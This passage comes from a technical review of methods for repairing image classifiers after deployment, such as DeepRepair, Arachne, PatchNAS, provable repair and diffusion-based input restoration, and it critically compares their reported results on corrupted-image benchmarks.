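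DeepRepair repaired each network separately for each corruption, for a total of 45 repairs. It measured the repair rate, which is the share of residual failures that the repaired network classified correctly. The source model scores 0% because the test contains only images that it got wrong. The repair rate therefore looks larger than the corresponding change in ordinary accuracy. For instance, a 50% repair rate on AllConvNet's brightness failures would mean correcting fewer than 5% of all the images with that corruption.

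The DeepRepair paper compares its method with four augmentation methods, including AugMix and Mixup, and two repair methods, SENSEI and few-shot guided mix, all used to fine-tune the same networks. The augmentation methods trained on the original training set plus the 1,000 labelled failures. This gave them correct labels, which the printed version of DeepRepair does not use, for images with exactly the damage in question.

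The failures come from only 10,000 pictures, so the same picture can be among both the collected and the residual failures at different severities. If AllConvNet misclassifies a picture at all five severities and one version is in the residual set, the chance that at least one of the other four is among the collected failures is about 13% under Gaussian noise and about 62% under brightness changes, where there are far fewer failures to choose from. A method that trains on labelled failures could benefit from this overlap by memorising the picture. DeepRepair cannot do so if it takes only style from the failures, so the overlap should favour its competitors. You et al., who later compared 16 repair methods, still criticise this design because the repair data come from the test set.

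### The results

DeepRepair had a higher repair rate than AugMix in 35 of the 45 cases:

| Corruption | AllConvNet: AugMix | AllConvNet: DeepRepair | DenseNet: AugMix | DenseNet: DeepRepair | WideResNet: AugMix | WideResNet: DeepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.19% | 55.19% | 48.18% | 61.51% | 65.59% | 67.80% |
| Shot noise | 32.40% | 61.32% | 53.62% | 64.16% | 69.73% | 69.44% |
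| Impulse noise | 41.23% | 50.98% | 57.66% | 57.93% | 71.57% | 71.10% |
| Defocus blur | 47.91% | 68.98% | 64.63% | 71.97% | 79.36% | 74.99% |
| Glass blur | 40.74% | 56.91% | 52.94% | 61.40% | 65.95% | 66.41% |
| Motion blur | 39.55% | 61.97% | 60.61% | 65.01% | 77.72% | 77.33% |
| Zoom blur | 48.13% | 67.34% | 63.92% | 73.14% | 81.17% | 80.42% |
| Snow | 38.51% | 59.70% | 57.23% | 67.73% | 68.77% | 71.26% |
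| Frost | 41.84% | 63.89% | 62.11% | 64.00% | 69.99% | 74.13% |
| Fog | 29.86% | 49.08% | 48.37% | 57.81% | 62.09% | 67.09% |
| Brightness | 33.26% | 44.74% | 50.90% | 56.94% | 65.65% | 62.37% |
| Contrast | 29.88% | 34.90% | 58.36% | 67.00% | 69.70% | 64.54% |
| Elastic distortion | 34.80% | 51.03% | 55.29% | 62.56% | 68.97% | 67.10% |
| Pixelation | 44.56% | 55.69% | 65.08% | 60.32% | 63.44% | 67.73% |
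| JPEG compression | 40.36% | 46.14% | 54.71% | 63.41% | 65.64% | 65.03% |
| Mean | 38.6% | 55.2% | 56.9% | 63.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |

DeepRepair's average lead over AugMix falls from 16.6 points on AllConvNet to 6.8 on DenseNet and 0.1 on WideResNet. For Gaussian noise alone, it falls from 19.0 to 13.3 to 2.2. On WideResNet, AugMix scored higher under nine of the 15 corruptions: shot noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. Yu and colleagues also list snow and pixelation, but their own figures show DeepRepair ahead on both. They conclude that AugMix suits elaborately designed networks, while DeepRepair works consistently on all three. The results are less encouraging for an engineer with a modern network, because copying the failures gave the smallest advantage over AugMix on the network most like theirs.

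The WideResNet results partly fit the idea that DeepRepair copies the look of the damage. It scored 5.0 points higher than AugMix on fog, 4.1 higher on frost and 2.5 higher on snow, all of which tint or whiten the whole image. It scored 4.4 points lower on defocus blur, which style transfer should copy badly. But it also scored 5.2 points lower on contrast and 3.3 lower on brightness, which should be the easiest corruptions to copy. Yu and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be partly chance.

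The other five methods did far worse. SENSEI and few-shot guided mix averaged between 11% and 15% on each of the three networks, and Mixup averaged between 8% and 10%, which is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues report relative improvements of more than 500% over SENSEI for three kinds of blur. These percentages are large mainly because SENSEI did so badly, with repair rates of only 7% to 9% for these blurs on AllConvNet.

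The journal version's abstract gives an average of 62.88% for the three convolutional networks. The preprint's 45 figures for DeepRepair have the same mean, so the journal version evidently keeps those results. Yu and colleagues added two recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. DeepRepair worked much less well on these, averaging 39.02%.

### Was the comparison with AugMix fair?

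Mixup's weak result is a reason to look more closely at the baselines. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained AllConvNet from scratch with Mixup, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.6%, compared with 30.8% after ordinary training. The Mixup network therefore corrected at least (30.8 − 24.6)/30.8, or 20%, of the ordinary network's failures, and more if it also made new errors. In the repair experiment, Mixup corrected fewer than 10% of AllConvNet's failures on average.

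One can compare AugMix and DeepRepair in a similar way. Multiplying each repair rate by the number of failures gives the error rate that the repaired networks would have if the repair had broken nothing. This is the best case, because the repair rate ignores damaged images that the source model got right and the repaired network gets wrong. The last column gives the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on all the damaged images after training with AugMix from scratch:

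| Network | Before repair | Repaired with AugMix, best case | Repaired with DeepRepair, best case | AugMix from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.7% | 18.8% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 30.0% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 11.2% |

On AllConvNet, fine-tuning with AugMix left an error of at least 18.8%, while training from scratch with AugMix reached 15.0%. The fine-tuned networks did worse even though they had the advantage of training on 1,000 labelled failures with the same corruption they were tested on. The training procedure probably explains the gap, though the results cannot confirm this. Yu and colleagues started from the deployed weights, used a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped when the validation loss had not fallen for ten passes through the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the same learning rate but lowered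 it gradually over 100 passes. Whatever the cause, much of DeepRepair's large lead on AllConvNet comes from a poor result for AugMix.

DeepRepair beats training from scratch with AugMix by at most 1.4 points on AllConvNet, 1.5 on DenseNet and 2.2 on WideResNet. The WideResNets in the two studies did not start from the same error rate. The lead on AllConvNet would disappear if the repair made the network misclassify just 2% of the corrupted images it had previously classified correctly. DeepRepair also needed a separate network for each corruption, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used one network for all 15, without using examples of failures. An engineer who has the training set and enough time to run DeepRepair should therefore consider retraining with AugMix first.

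### How much the failures contribute

Yu and colleagues tested whether repairing a network for one corruption makes it less accurate on other images. On clean images, AllConvNet's accuracy did not fall, and the accuracies of DenseNet and WideResNet rose. But AugMix alone has nearly the same effect. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it changed the clean error from 6.1% to 6.5% for AllConvNet, from 5.8% to 4.9% for DenseNet and from 5.2% to 4.9% for WideResNet.

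Yu and colleagues also tested each AllConvNet repaired for one corruption on the failures from the other 14. The repair rates were about as high as for the corruption it was repaired for. They present this as a strength, which it is for an operator, but it is also the best evidence that the method does not work mainly by copying the damage. If a network repaired with noisy reference images improves about as much on fog as on noise, most of the improvement must come from something all the repairs share, such as more varied training images or the consistency term.

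A more direct test would run DeepRepair with unrelated styles, such as paintings, and leave everything else the same. The only ablation Yu and colleagues report removes the clusters and draws reference images at random from all the failures:

| Network | Mean repair rate without clusters | Mean repair rate with clusters | Corruptions where clusters helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 53.8% | 55.2% | 10 of 15 |
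| DenseNet | 61.9% | 63.7% | 11 of 15 |
| WideResNet | 66.7% | 69.8% | 12 of 15 |

The clusters raised the repair rate in 33 of 45 cases, by an average of 2.1 points over all 45. Two cases account for more than a third of the total gain, and the average over the other 43 is 1.4 points. In those two cases, clusters raised DenseNet's repair rate for Gaussian noise from 43.93% to 61.51%, and WideResNet's for shot noise from 50.80% to 69.44%. Better reference images do not easily explain such large gains. Shot noise looks much like Gaussian noise, yet DenseNet's repair rate for shot noise was 61.10% without clusters, and clusters added only three points. It is more plausible that the runs without clusters went badly in the two cases with large gains.

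Without clusters, the style-guided repair of WideResNet, the strongest network, averaged 66.7%, three points below plain AugMix. Adding clusters made up for this deficit.

### Larger networks and harder images

*ArchRepair* (2021), from a group that overlaps with DeepRepair's, repeats the comparison with ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 undamaged test images that each network had misclassified and measured accuracy on the remaining test images. On CIFAR-10, DeepRepair raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points. Before repair, however, the networks had only 85% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 93% for AllConvNet in the original study. They may not have been fully trained, in which case any further training could have helped.

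On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 100,000 training images, DeepRepair raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points on the three ResNets and lowered it by 1.8 points on DenseNet-121. *ArchRepair* also reports repairs of ResNet-18 for each of the 15 corruptions of Tiny-ImageNet. The network's average accuracy rose only from 13.7% to 14.4%, so it still misclassified about six out of seven corrupted images. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points for contrast and 2.5 for frost, but fell for shot noise, impulse noise and motion blur. These figures cover all images with the given corruption except the collected failures, so they include any new errors the repair introduced.

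Later training methods have also achieved lower error than DeepRepair on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark used to evaluate it, without using any failed images. Siedel and colleagues combined painting styles with a million synthetic images from a generative model and reached 93.54% accuracy, an error of about 6.5%. DeepRepair's lowest error with WideResNet was 9.0%. The comparison is rough because the later method used far more training images and trained a new network, but it suggests that adding general variety to the training data can reduce error more than imitating known damage.

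### What a repair costs

DeepRepair needs a lot of computing time as well as the original training set. Yu and colleagues allow up to 500 passes, with early stopping, while Hendrycks and colleagues trained AllConvNet and WideResNet from scratch in 100 passes and DenseNet in 200. In *ArchRepair*, training and repairing one network for one CIFAR-10 test condition took about 12 hours on average across all the methods compared, and up to 50 hours. DeepRepair itself may have taken more or less than the average.

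The repair also assumes that the collected failures share one type of corruption. In the experiments, all 1,000 came from one corruption program, although at different severities. A real car would collect a mixture of signs in fog, signs at dusk, blurred signs, and clear photographs that the network got wrong. Clustering might separate these, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on failures of one type at a time. The clear photographs have no corruption to copy, so using them as reference images would add ordinary variety at best.

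## Repairs that edit weights or add a patch network

DeepRepair uses collected failures to restyle the training set, but engineers can also use them to choose ordinary image alterations, search for better values of a few weights, or train a second network that handles damaged images. You et al. found that methods that change the model itself were best at fixing errors. But no method achieved the best repair performance while also improving accuracy and leaving other properties unharmed.

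### Better training images

Few-shot guided mix uses labelled failures and the original training set to retrain the whole network. Ren and colleagues start from seven alterations: automatic contrast stretching, rotation, inversion of the brightest pixels, and the four combinations of these. The method has three steps:

1. Apply all seven alterations to each failure and blend the results. Use gradient descent to find blending weights with which the network classifies the blend correctly.
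2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made of several bell curves, to the blending weights from all the failures.
3. For each training image, draw two sets of blending weights from this distribution, make two blends, and train on them with the AugMix loss.

The first step finds alterations that undo the damage, but the third step applies them to undamaged images. If the failures are foggy images, contrast stretching probably makes them easier to classify, so it gets a high weight. Stretching the contrast of clear training photographs then makes them look even less like the foggy images.

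The published test doesn't reveal this problem, because Ren and colleagues damaged the test images with blends of the same seven alterations. Their repaired WideResNet correctly classified 27.2% of the residual failures, compared with 26.3% for AugMix with the same alterations. When both methods trained only on the 1,000 failures, the difference was larger, at 26.9% against 22.3%, so the method is most useful to someone without the original training set. On failures from three other random blends, the method's accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 23.1%.

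SENSEI, introduced in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020), needs no collected failures. It adapts fuzzing, which tests a program by mutating its inputs until the program fails. For each training image, SENSEI keeps several lists of settings, such as "rotate by 10 degrees, shift by 5%". On each pass through the training set, a genetic algorithm makes new lists by changing one setting or joining parts of two lists. SENSEI applies each list to the original image, trains on the version with the highest loss, and keeps the lists that produced the highest losses for the next pass.

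Gao and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly in every altered version. One road-sign classifier was 98.0% accurate on unaltered images, but its robust accuracy under rotation, shifting and shearing was 3.2%. Training with random alterations raised this to 77.6%, training on the worst of ten random alterations to 85.8%, and SENSEI to 90.8%.

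SENSEI's main weakness for repair is that it works during the original training. Gao and colleagues also tried finding the worst versions after training, then retraining on them for five more passes. This gave an average robust accuracy of 43.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.7% for SENSEI. The engineer must also know which alterations to search. SENSEI covers changes of position, size, brightness and contrast, but not blur, noise or fog.

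Fuzzing can still help after training. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compared 84 fuzzing configurations on four image datasets. Retraining on the generated images raised robustness by an average of 77.5 points, while performance on ordinary images fell by less than 3 points. The test images also came from fuzzing, so the gain is evidence of robustness to the same kinds of alteration but not to new weather conditions.

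### Searching for new weights

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than confusing two parking signs, but ordinary retraining lowers the average loss, so it may leave the dangerous error in place. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne to correct such specific errors. Arachne takes failures of one kind and some correctly classified inputs, and returns new values for a small number of weights.

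The first version changed only weights in the last layer. The revised paper, *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), extends the search to other layers:

1. For each weight, measure the gradient, which is how strongly a small change in the weight affects the loss on the failures. Divide its size by one plus the same quantity for correct inputs.
2. Measure the weight's forward impact, which is its share of the input to its neuron multiplied by that neuron's effect on the output. Divide this in the same way.
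3. Discard a weight if another weight scores higher on both measures.
4. Search for new values for the remaining weights.

If four weights have gradient and impact scores of (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4), Arachne discards only the third, because the second scores higher on both measures.

The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate patches, each a list of new weight values. To propose a new value for a weight, it takes that weight's values in three candidates and computes v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃). With values of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.40 and F = 0.5, the proposal is 0.65. A new list replaces an old one if its fitness is at least as high. The first version of Arachne, which used a different search algorithm, defined fitness as

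(N_patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of failures that the patch corrects, and N_intact is the number of correct inputs that stay correct. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the failures and the correct inputs, respectively. If the two losses are equal and do not change, a patch that corrects ten failures and breaks nine correct inputs counts as an improvement.

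The first version of Arachne removed 27.5% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's most frequent type of error. Patches from the revised version corrected an average of 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted kind. Arachne also raised a gender classifier's accuracy on images of women from 86.8% to 88.8%.

These results don't show that Arachne can repair a network for fog, which causes many kinds of misclassification at once. Sohn and colleagues themselves question whether a malfunctioning network contains a "fault", since nobody wrote an error into it. Ren and colleagues argue that in complex networks, where some connections skip layers, each weight's influence spreads so widely that trying to locate the weights responsible for a failure may be futile.

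Apricot trains several networks of the same design as the deployed one on subsets of the original training data, then moves the deployed network's weights towards the average of the others' (Fang, Li and colleagues, *PatchNAS*, 2023). It therefore needs the original training set. Sohn and colleagues criticise it for taking hours and for aiming at overall accuracy instead of particular errors. In their comparison, it corrected 10.2% of the unseen errors.

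### Adding a second network

PatchNAS leaves the deployed network's weights alone and trains a small patch network to correct its intermediate features. It needs some labelled failures, unlabelled images from the place of use, and the original training set. The steps are:

1. Divide the network into stages, which are groups of layers with feature maps of the same size. Attach a small classifier, called a probe, to each stage.
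2. Find the stage most involved in each failure, using Fisher information. For a single weight, this is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the label.
3. Train a gate to predict these values from an image's features. If their sum exceeds a threshold, the image is a likely failure.
4. Choose the patch's structure by testing 200 random designs on tasks that need no human labels, such as detecting how far a program has rotated an image.
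5. Train the chosen patch on the labelled failures and on the training images that trigger the gate.

In use, the patch runs only when the gate flags an image. It receives the same features as the faulty stage, and PatchNAS adds the patch's output to the stage's output. For example, if fog lowers a feature from 0.9 to 0.2, an ideal patch would add 0.7.

Fang and colleagues gave each method 100 labelled failures per CIFAR-10 corruption. Under fog, PatchNAS corrected 37.8% of the residual failures for AllConvNet, 32.7% for WideResNet and 33.5% for DenseNet, compared with 32.8%, 32.2% and 31.6% for DeepRepair. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, PatchNAS corrected 34% to 37% of the residual failures, leaving about two-thirds wrong. When the failures came from a mixture of all 15 corruptions, PatchNAS corrected 30.3% on WideResNet, while plain AugMix corrected 34.6%. This is a serious limitation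 because a real car's failures would also be mixed.

A patch network can change a model's answers even when the original weights are kept. Fang and colleagues' argument that accuracy on normal images will not fall holds only if the gate stays closed for those images. Their counts of training samples imply that between 3% and 5.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images opened it. The patch trains on these images, which should limit the harm, but it can still change the network's answers on them.

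*DeepPatch* is simpler and needs no original training data. Engineers copy the network and retrain the copy on corrupted images, which usually makes it better on corrupted images and worse on clean ones. They also train an arbiter, a classifier that judges whether an image is clean or corrupted. Clean images go to the original network and corrupted images to the copy. Unlike PatchNAS, it selects between two complete networks instead of correcting features inside one. (Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *DeepPatch*, describe an unrelated method with the same name, which defends against deliberately manipulated images.)

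| | Full fine-tuning | PatchNAS | DeepPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | Usually all | All for the probes; 3% to 5.5% for the patch | None |
| Images from use | Labelled failures | Labelled failures and unlabelled images | Corrupted images |
| New parameters to install | The whole network | 8% to 23% of the network's size | A second full network and an arbiter |
| Original weights | Replaced | Kept | Kept |

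PatchNAS repaired most networks within ten minutes of receiving the failures, whereas many of the other methods took hours. This time excludes the probes and the initial training for the patch search, which engineers can prepare in advance. Small patches would suit a carmaker that needs different repairs for snowy and humid regions. A hospital without the training images could use DeepPatch, provided the arbiter detects the damage. If a new scanner produces an unfamiliar kind of image, the arbiter may send it to the wrong network.

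### Changing the architecture

*ArchRepair* changes the operations as well as the weights in one block, a group of neighbouring layers. To choose the block, it counts how often neurons are active on misclassified and correctly classified inputs, and combines these counts with the gradients. It then treats the block as a graph whose nodes hold features and whose edges are possible operations, such as convolutions, and optimises the operations and weights together.

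The case for repairing blocks is weaker than the paper suggests. Its preliminary experiment used 100 failures to choose which part of a network to adjust, then trained only that part on the ordinary training set. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.00% before repair, 85.18% after adjusting one neuron, 85.19% after adjusting one block and 85.73% after adjusting the whole network. Block repair took about half as long as whole-network repair, but its accuracy was only 0.01 percentage points higher than that of single-neuron repair.

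The full method did better, with average improvements of 3.9% on clean data and 7.8% on corrupted data across the networks tested. The preliminary experiment kept the architecture fixed, so these gains may come largely from the new operations. However, the full method requires changing the network's structure, which may be impossible if its hardware supports only the original design.

### What a provable repair guarantees

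Provable repair guarantees that the repaired network will classify particular images correctly, which none of the methods above does. In its simplest form, it changes only the last layer, which multiplies features by weights and adds up the results. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, each image's features do too, so engineers can write "this image must get this label" as a linear inequality in the weights.

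Suppose a classifier distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs using two features, h₁ and h₂. It computes the score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ with weights (1, −1), and returns "stop sign" if s is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. Image A, a foggy stop sign, has features (1, 2) and a score of −1, so the classifier misreads it. Image B, a speed limit sign, has features (1, 4) and a score of −3, so the classifier labels it correctly.

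The engineer wants A to score at least 1 and B to score at most −1, with the smallest total change to the weights. If the changes are d₁ and d₂, the problem is:

- minimise |d₁| + |d₂|
- subject to d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 2, for image A
- and d₁ + 4d₂ ≤ 2, for image B

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. Subtracting the first constraint from the second shows that d₂ cannot be positive, so d₁ must be at least 2. The smallest change is therefore d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0, and the new weights are (3, −1). If the engineer had specified only image A, the smallest change would have been d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. That would have given B a score of 1, turning a correct answer into an error.

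The repaired classifier satisfies both constraints, but consider two signs that the engineer did not name:

| Image | Features | Score before | Score after | Covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: foggy stop sign | (1, 2) | −1, wrong | 1, right | Yes |
| B: speed limit sign | (1, 4) | −3, right | −1, right | Yes |
| C: another foggy stop sign | (1, 3.5) | −2.5, wrong | −0.5, wrong | No |
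| D: another speed limit sign | (1, 2.5) | −1.5, right | 0.5, wrong | No |

The network still misclassifies image C, and image D is a negative flip, an error that the repair introduced. If two signs with different labels had identical features, no change to the last layer could satisfy both constraints.

Engineers can also extend the guarantee from single points to regions. A linear score on a line segment is lowest at one of the ends, so if both ends meet a minimum score, every point between them does too. The same holds for a polytope, a region with flat sides, if all its corners meet the minimum. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that reduce repair to linear programming, PRDNN and APRNN, and APRNN works with polytopes.

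A region might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 2%. A foggy photograph of another sign differs in most of its pixels, so it lies far outside that region. To cover fog in general, the engineer would need inequalities that include every foggy image of a stop sign and exclude every image of anything else, and those inequalities would already be a working classifier.

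Sun and colleagues found that APRNN, a provable repair method, can reduce accuracy on inputs its guarantee doesn't cover. They used it to protect networks against adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors. On a road-sign classifier, APRNN reduced the attack success rate by 96.7%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about a third. On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy barely changed, but the attack success rate fell by only 68.6%.

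### Repairs of backdoors, controllers and language models

Sun and colleagues' method, SHARPEN, repairs a network without using gradients to adjust the weights. It first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the faulty output using Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors. It then samples many combinations of changes to the neurons that appear to contribute most, scores them, and samples more near the best ones. The score rewards removing the fault and penalises lost accuracy and large changes.

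SHARPEN was tested on adversarial images, unfair predictions, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network return an attacker's chosen label. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the backdoor success rate by an average of 98.7% and accuracy by about 1%. Changing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on the backdoor, so the choice of neurons mattered. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because the gain reported for one of them would put its accuracy above 100%.

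Sun and colleagues did not test natural distribution shift, and their backdoor procedure would be hard to apply to it. SHARPEN finds a backdoor by comparing the attacked network with a clean version of it. When fog causes the errors, the network hasn't changed, so there is no clean version to compare it with.

A second line of work repairs proofs of safety. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that must avoid obstacles. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every starting position and positive in every unsafe region. If no step by the controller can raise the function from zero or below to a positive value, the system can never enter an unsafe region. A new obstacle adds an unsafe region that the old certificate doesn't cover.

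Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and repair the certificate only inside it. They first solve a linear program for the last layer of the certificate's network, much as in the road-sign example, but this one minimises constraint violations instead of the change to the weights. The program checks a grid of positions, with safety margins large enough to cover the positions in between. If it finds no valid certificate, they adjust the controller as well, and if that fails, they retrain both within the box. Finally, they check movements into and out of the box.

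The method restored the guarantee for all five new obstacles on each of four simulated tasks. Repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining from scratch in cases where retraining also succeeded. Repairing for the first obstacle was sometimes slow, taking 932 seconds for a pendulum, but later repairs usually needed only the linear program. Average reward, which measures how well the controller does its task, fell by 16.2%.

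These experiments test a change after deployment, but the change is closer to concept shift than to fog, because an obstacle appearing in a given position changes the right action there. The method also receives the obstacle's location from a separate perception system. If fog hides the obstacle from the cameras, the certificate will not include it.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) repaired binding errors in language models, in which a model mixes up which item belongs to which name. Each prompt gave six names, each with an action word, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could often read the correct word even when the model gave a wrong one. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers shifted the activations from the average for the model's word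 towards the average for the probe's word. The weights stayed the same, and the repair itself needed no correct label.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32.3% to 75.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89.0%, gained only 0.7 points. The repair also made between 3% and 36% of each model's correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. In a separate implementation with a fixed layer and strength, the repair corrected at most 18.9% of errors on four smaller models, so the layer and strength need tuning for each model.

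Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether their probe could still help detect errors under distribution shift. They trained the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distracting text. On all six models, comparing the probe's output with the model's answer still identified errors better than the model's own confidence did, although on one model this advantage disappeared when two changes were combined. The team did not test whether shifting the activations still corrected the answers under these changes.

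## Restyling the input and leaving the network unchanged

DeepRepair alters training images to resemble those the network failed on, then retrains the network. A program can instead alter each incoming image to resemble the training data and pass the result to the original network. For a road-sign classifier trained on clear photographs, the program would remove fog from each image before classification.

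Restyling the input needs no labelled failures. Most of the methods below also treat each image on its own, so it doesn't matter whether the previous image was foggy, dark or blurred. The weights stay the same, but the network now classifies restyled images, and a mistake in the restyling can cause a mistake in the classification.

### Moving an image to the nearest training domain

The cheapest version leaves the pixels alone and changes the feature statistics inside the network. Park, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Style Shifting*, start from a network trained on several domains, which are sets of images with a common look, such as photographs or cartoons. At one early layer they record the mean and standard deviation of every channel, averaged over each domain. Call this list of numbers Φₙ for domain n, and let Φ_S be the average of all N lists. An incoming image has its own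 list, Φ(t). The program moves the image if

(1/N) Σₙ ‖Φ(t) − Φₙ‖ > α × (1/N) Σₙ ‖Φ_S − Φₙ‖

The left side is the image's average distance from the training domains. The right side is α times the domains' average distance from their centre. Park and colleagues set α to 3. If the image is too far away, the program finds the nearest domain and uses the AdaIN formula to give the image that domain's means and standard deviations. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged.

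Suppose there is one channel and two training domains, daylight and dusk. Daylight has mean 10, dusk has mean 4, and both have standard deviation 5. Each lies 3 away from their centre, (7, 5), so the threshold is 9. A foggy photograph with values (22, 18, 18, 22) has mean 20 and standard deviation 2. It is 10.4 from daylight and 16.3 from dusk. The average, 13.4, is above the threshold, so the program gives the photograph daylight's mean and standard deviation, and its values become (15, 5, 5, 15). A slightly hazy photograph with mean 12 and standard deviation 4 has an average distance of 5.1, so the program leaves it unchanged.

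Park and colleagues tested the rule on PACS, a collection of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches in seven classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the domains and tested it on the fourth. MixStyle is a training method that blends the feature statistics of different images:

| Test domain | Ordinary training | With shifting | MixStyle training | With shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.0% | 73.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
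| Cartoon | 74.7% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Photo | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Sketch | 65.7% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 78.7% |

Only the sketches gained much, as would be expected, because their statistics are far from those of the other three domains. The gains were larger when the network had trained on only one domain. In that setting, shifting every test image raised MixStyle networks' average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.4%.

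The threshold helps on some domains. Removing it, so that every image moved to its nearest domain, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on art and 0.6 on photographs but raised it by 1.6 on cartoons. The choice of layer matters far more. Shifting after the last of ResNet-18's four blocks reduced average accuracy to 20%, compared with 85% after the second block. Statistics in late layers differ mainly between classes, so changing them erases information about what the image shows.

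The method also assumes that the network was trained on every class in every style. Otherwise, it may shift an image of a dog to a domain that had no dogs in training. When each class appeared in only one training domain, shifting changed the average accuracy of three kinds of network by between −0.8 and +0.3 points. To address this, Park and colleagues restyle some features during training so that each class appears in more styles, but this doesn't help a network that is already deployed.

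### Restoring images with a diffusion model

A hospital with a closed product can't reach the network's inner layers, so it has to change the image itself. One tool for this is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to restore damaged images. They call the method diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA). It has four steps:

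1. Add noise to the incoming image x. After t steps the noisy image is xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε, where ε is random Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. Stop at step N.
2. Remove the noise one step at a time. At each step, the model's estimate of the noise also gives a rough version of the finished picture.
3. Compare this rough version with the incoming image. Shrink both by a factor of four and enlarge them again, which leaves only the broad shapes, and adjust the picture to bring the two closer.
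4. Classify the incoming image and the restored image, average the two sets of class probabilities, and choose the class with the highest average.

The amount of noise is a compromise. Suppose the edge of a road sign is a difference of 1 between neighbouring pixels, and the damage consists of specks with a height of 0.2:

| ᾱ at step N | Edge | Specks | Added noise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
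| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 | The specks survive |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | The noise hides the specks but not the edge |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.95 | The noise hides both |

If too little noise is added, the diffusion model keeps the specks as part of the picture, and if too much is added, it has to generate the sign from scratch and may produce a different one. The guidance in step 3 eases this problem by preserving the broad shapes. On images with shot noise, ResNet-50 reached 48.7% accuracy with the full restoration, 19.5% without the guidance, and 20.7% with the guidance but starting from pure noise.

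The guidance also preserves fog, because fog changes broad areas of the image, which step 3 holds in place. Gao and colleagues found that DDA cleans up noise and JPEG artefacts well but fails on fog, frost and changed brightness. They suggest another reason, that the diffusion model may have learned to treat hazy pictures as natural. Looser guidance, with a factor of eight, raised accuracy under glass blur from 12.0% to 19.7% but lowered it under shot noise from 48.7% to 40.4%, so an operator would need to know the type of damage to choose the best setting. DDA's strengths are roughly the opposite of those expected from style transfer, which should copy haze well and noise less reliably.

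Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer designs than ResNet-50, and the letters T and B mark small and large versions:

| Network | Damaged image only | Restored image only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
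| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

Restoration alone made the two largest networks worse, and only combining the predictions for the damaged and restored images helped all five. Averaging the probabilities gives more weight to the more confident prediction. If the network gives "stop sign" 0.4 and "speed limit" 0.6 for the damaged image, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the restored one, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35 and the answer is "stop sign". If restoration has ruined the image, the probabilities for the restored version are often spread over many classes, so the prediction for the damaged image determines the answer. This protection fails when the network is confident in a wrong answer for the restored image.

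Even the combination helped little on a second set of ten corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.4%, but Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T each lost up to one percentage point. DDA is therefore most useful for older networks and fine-grained damage.

### Using the classifier to guide the restoration

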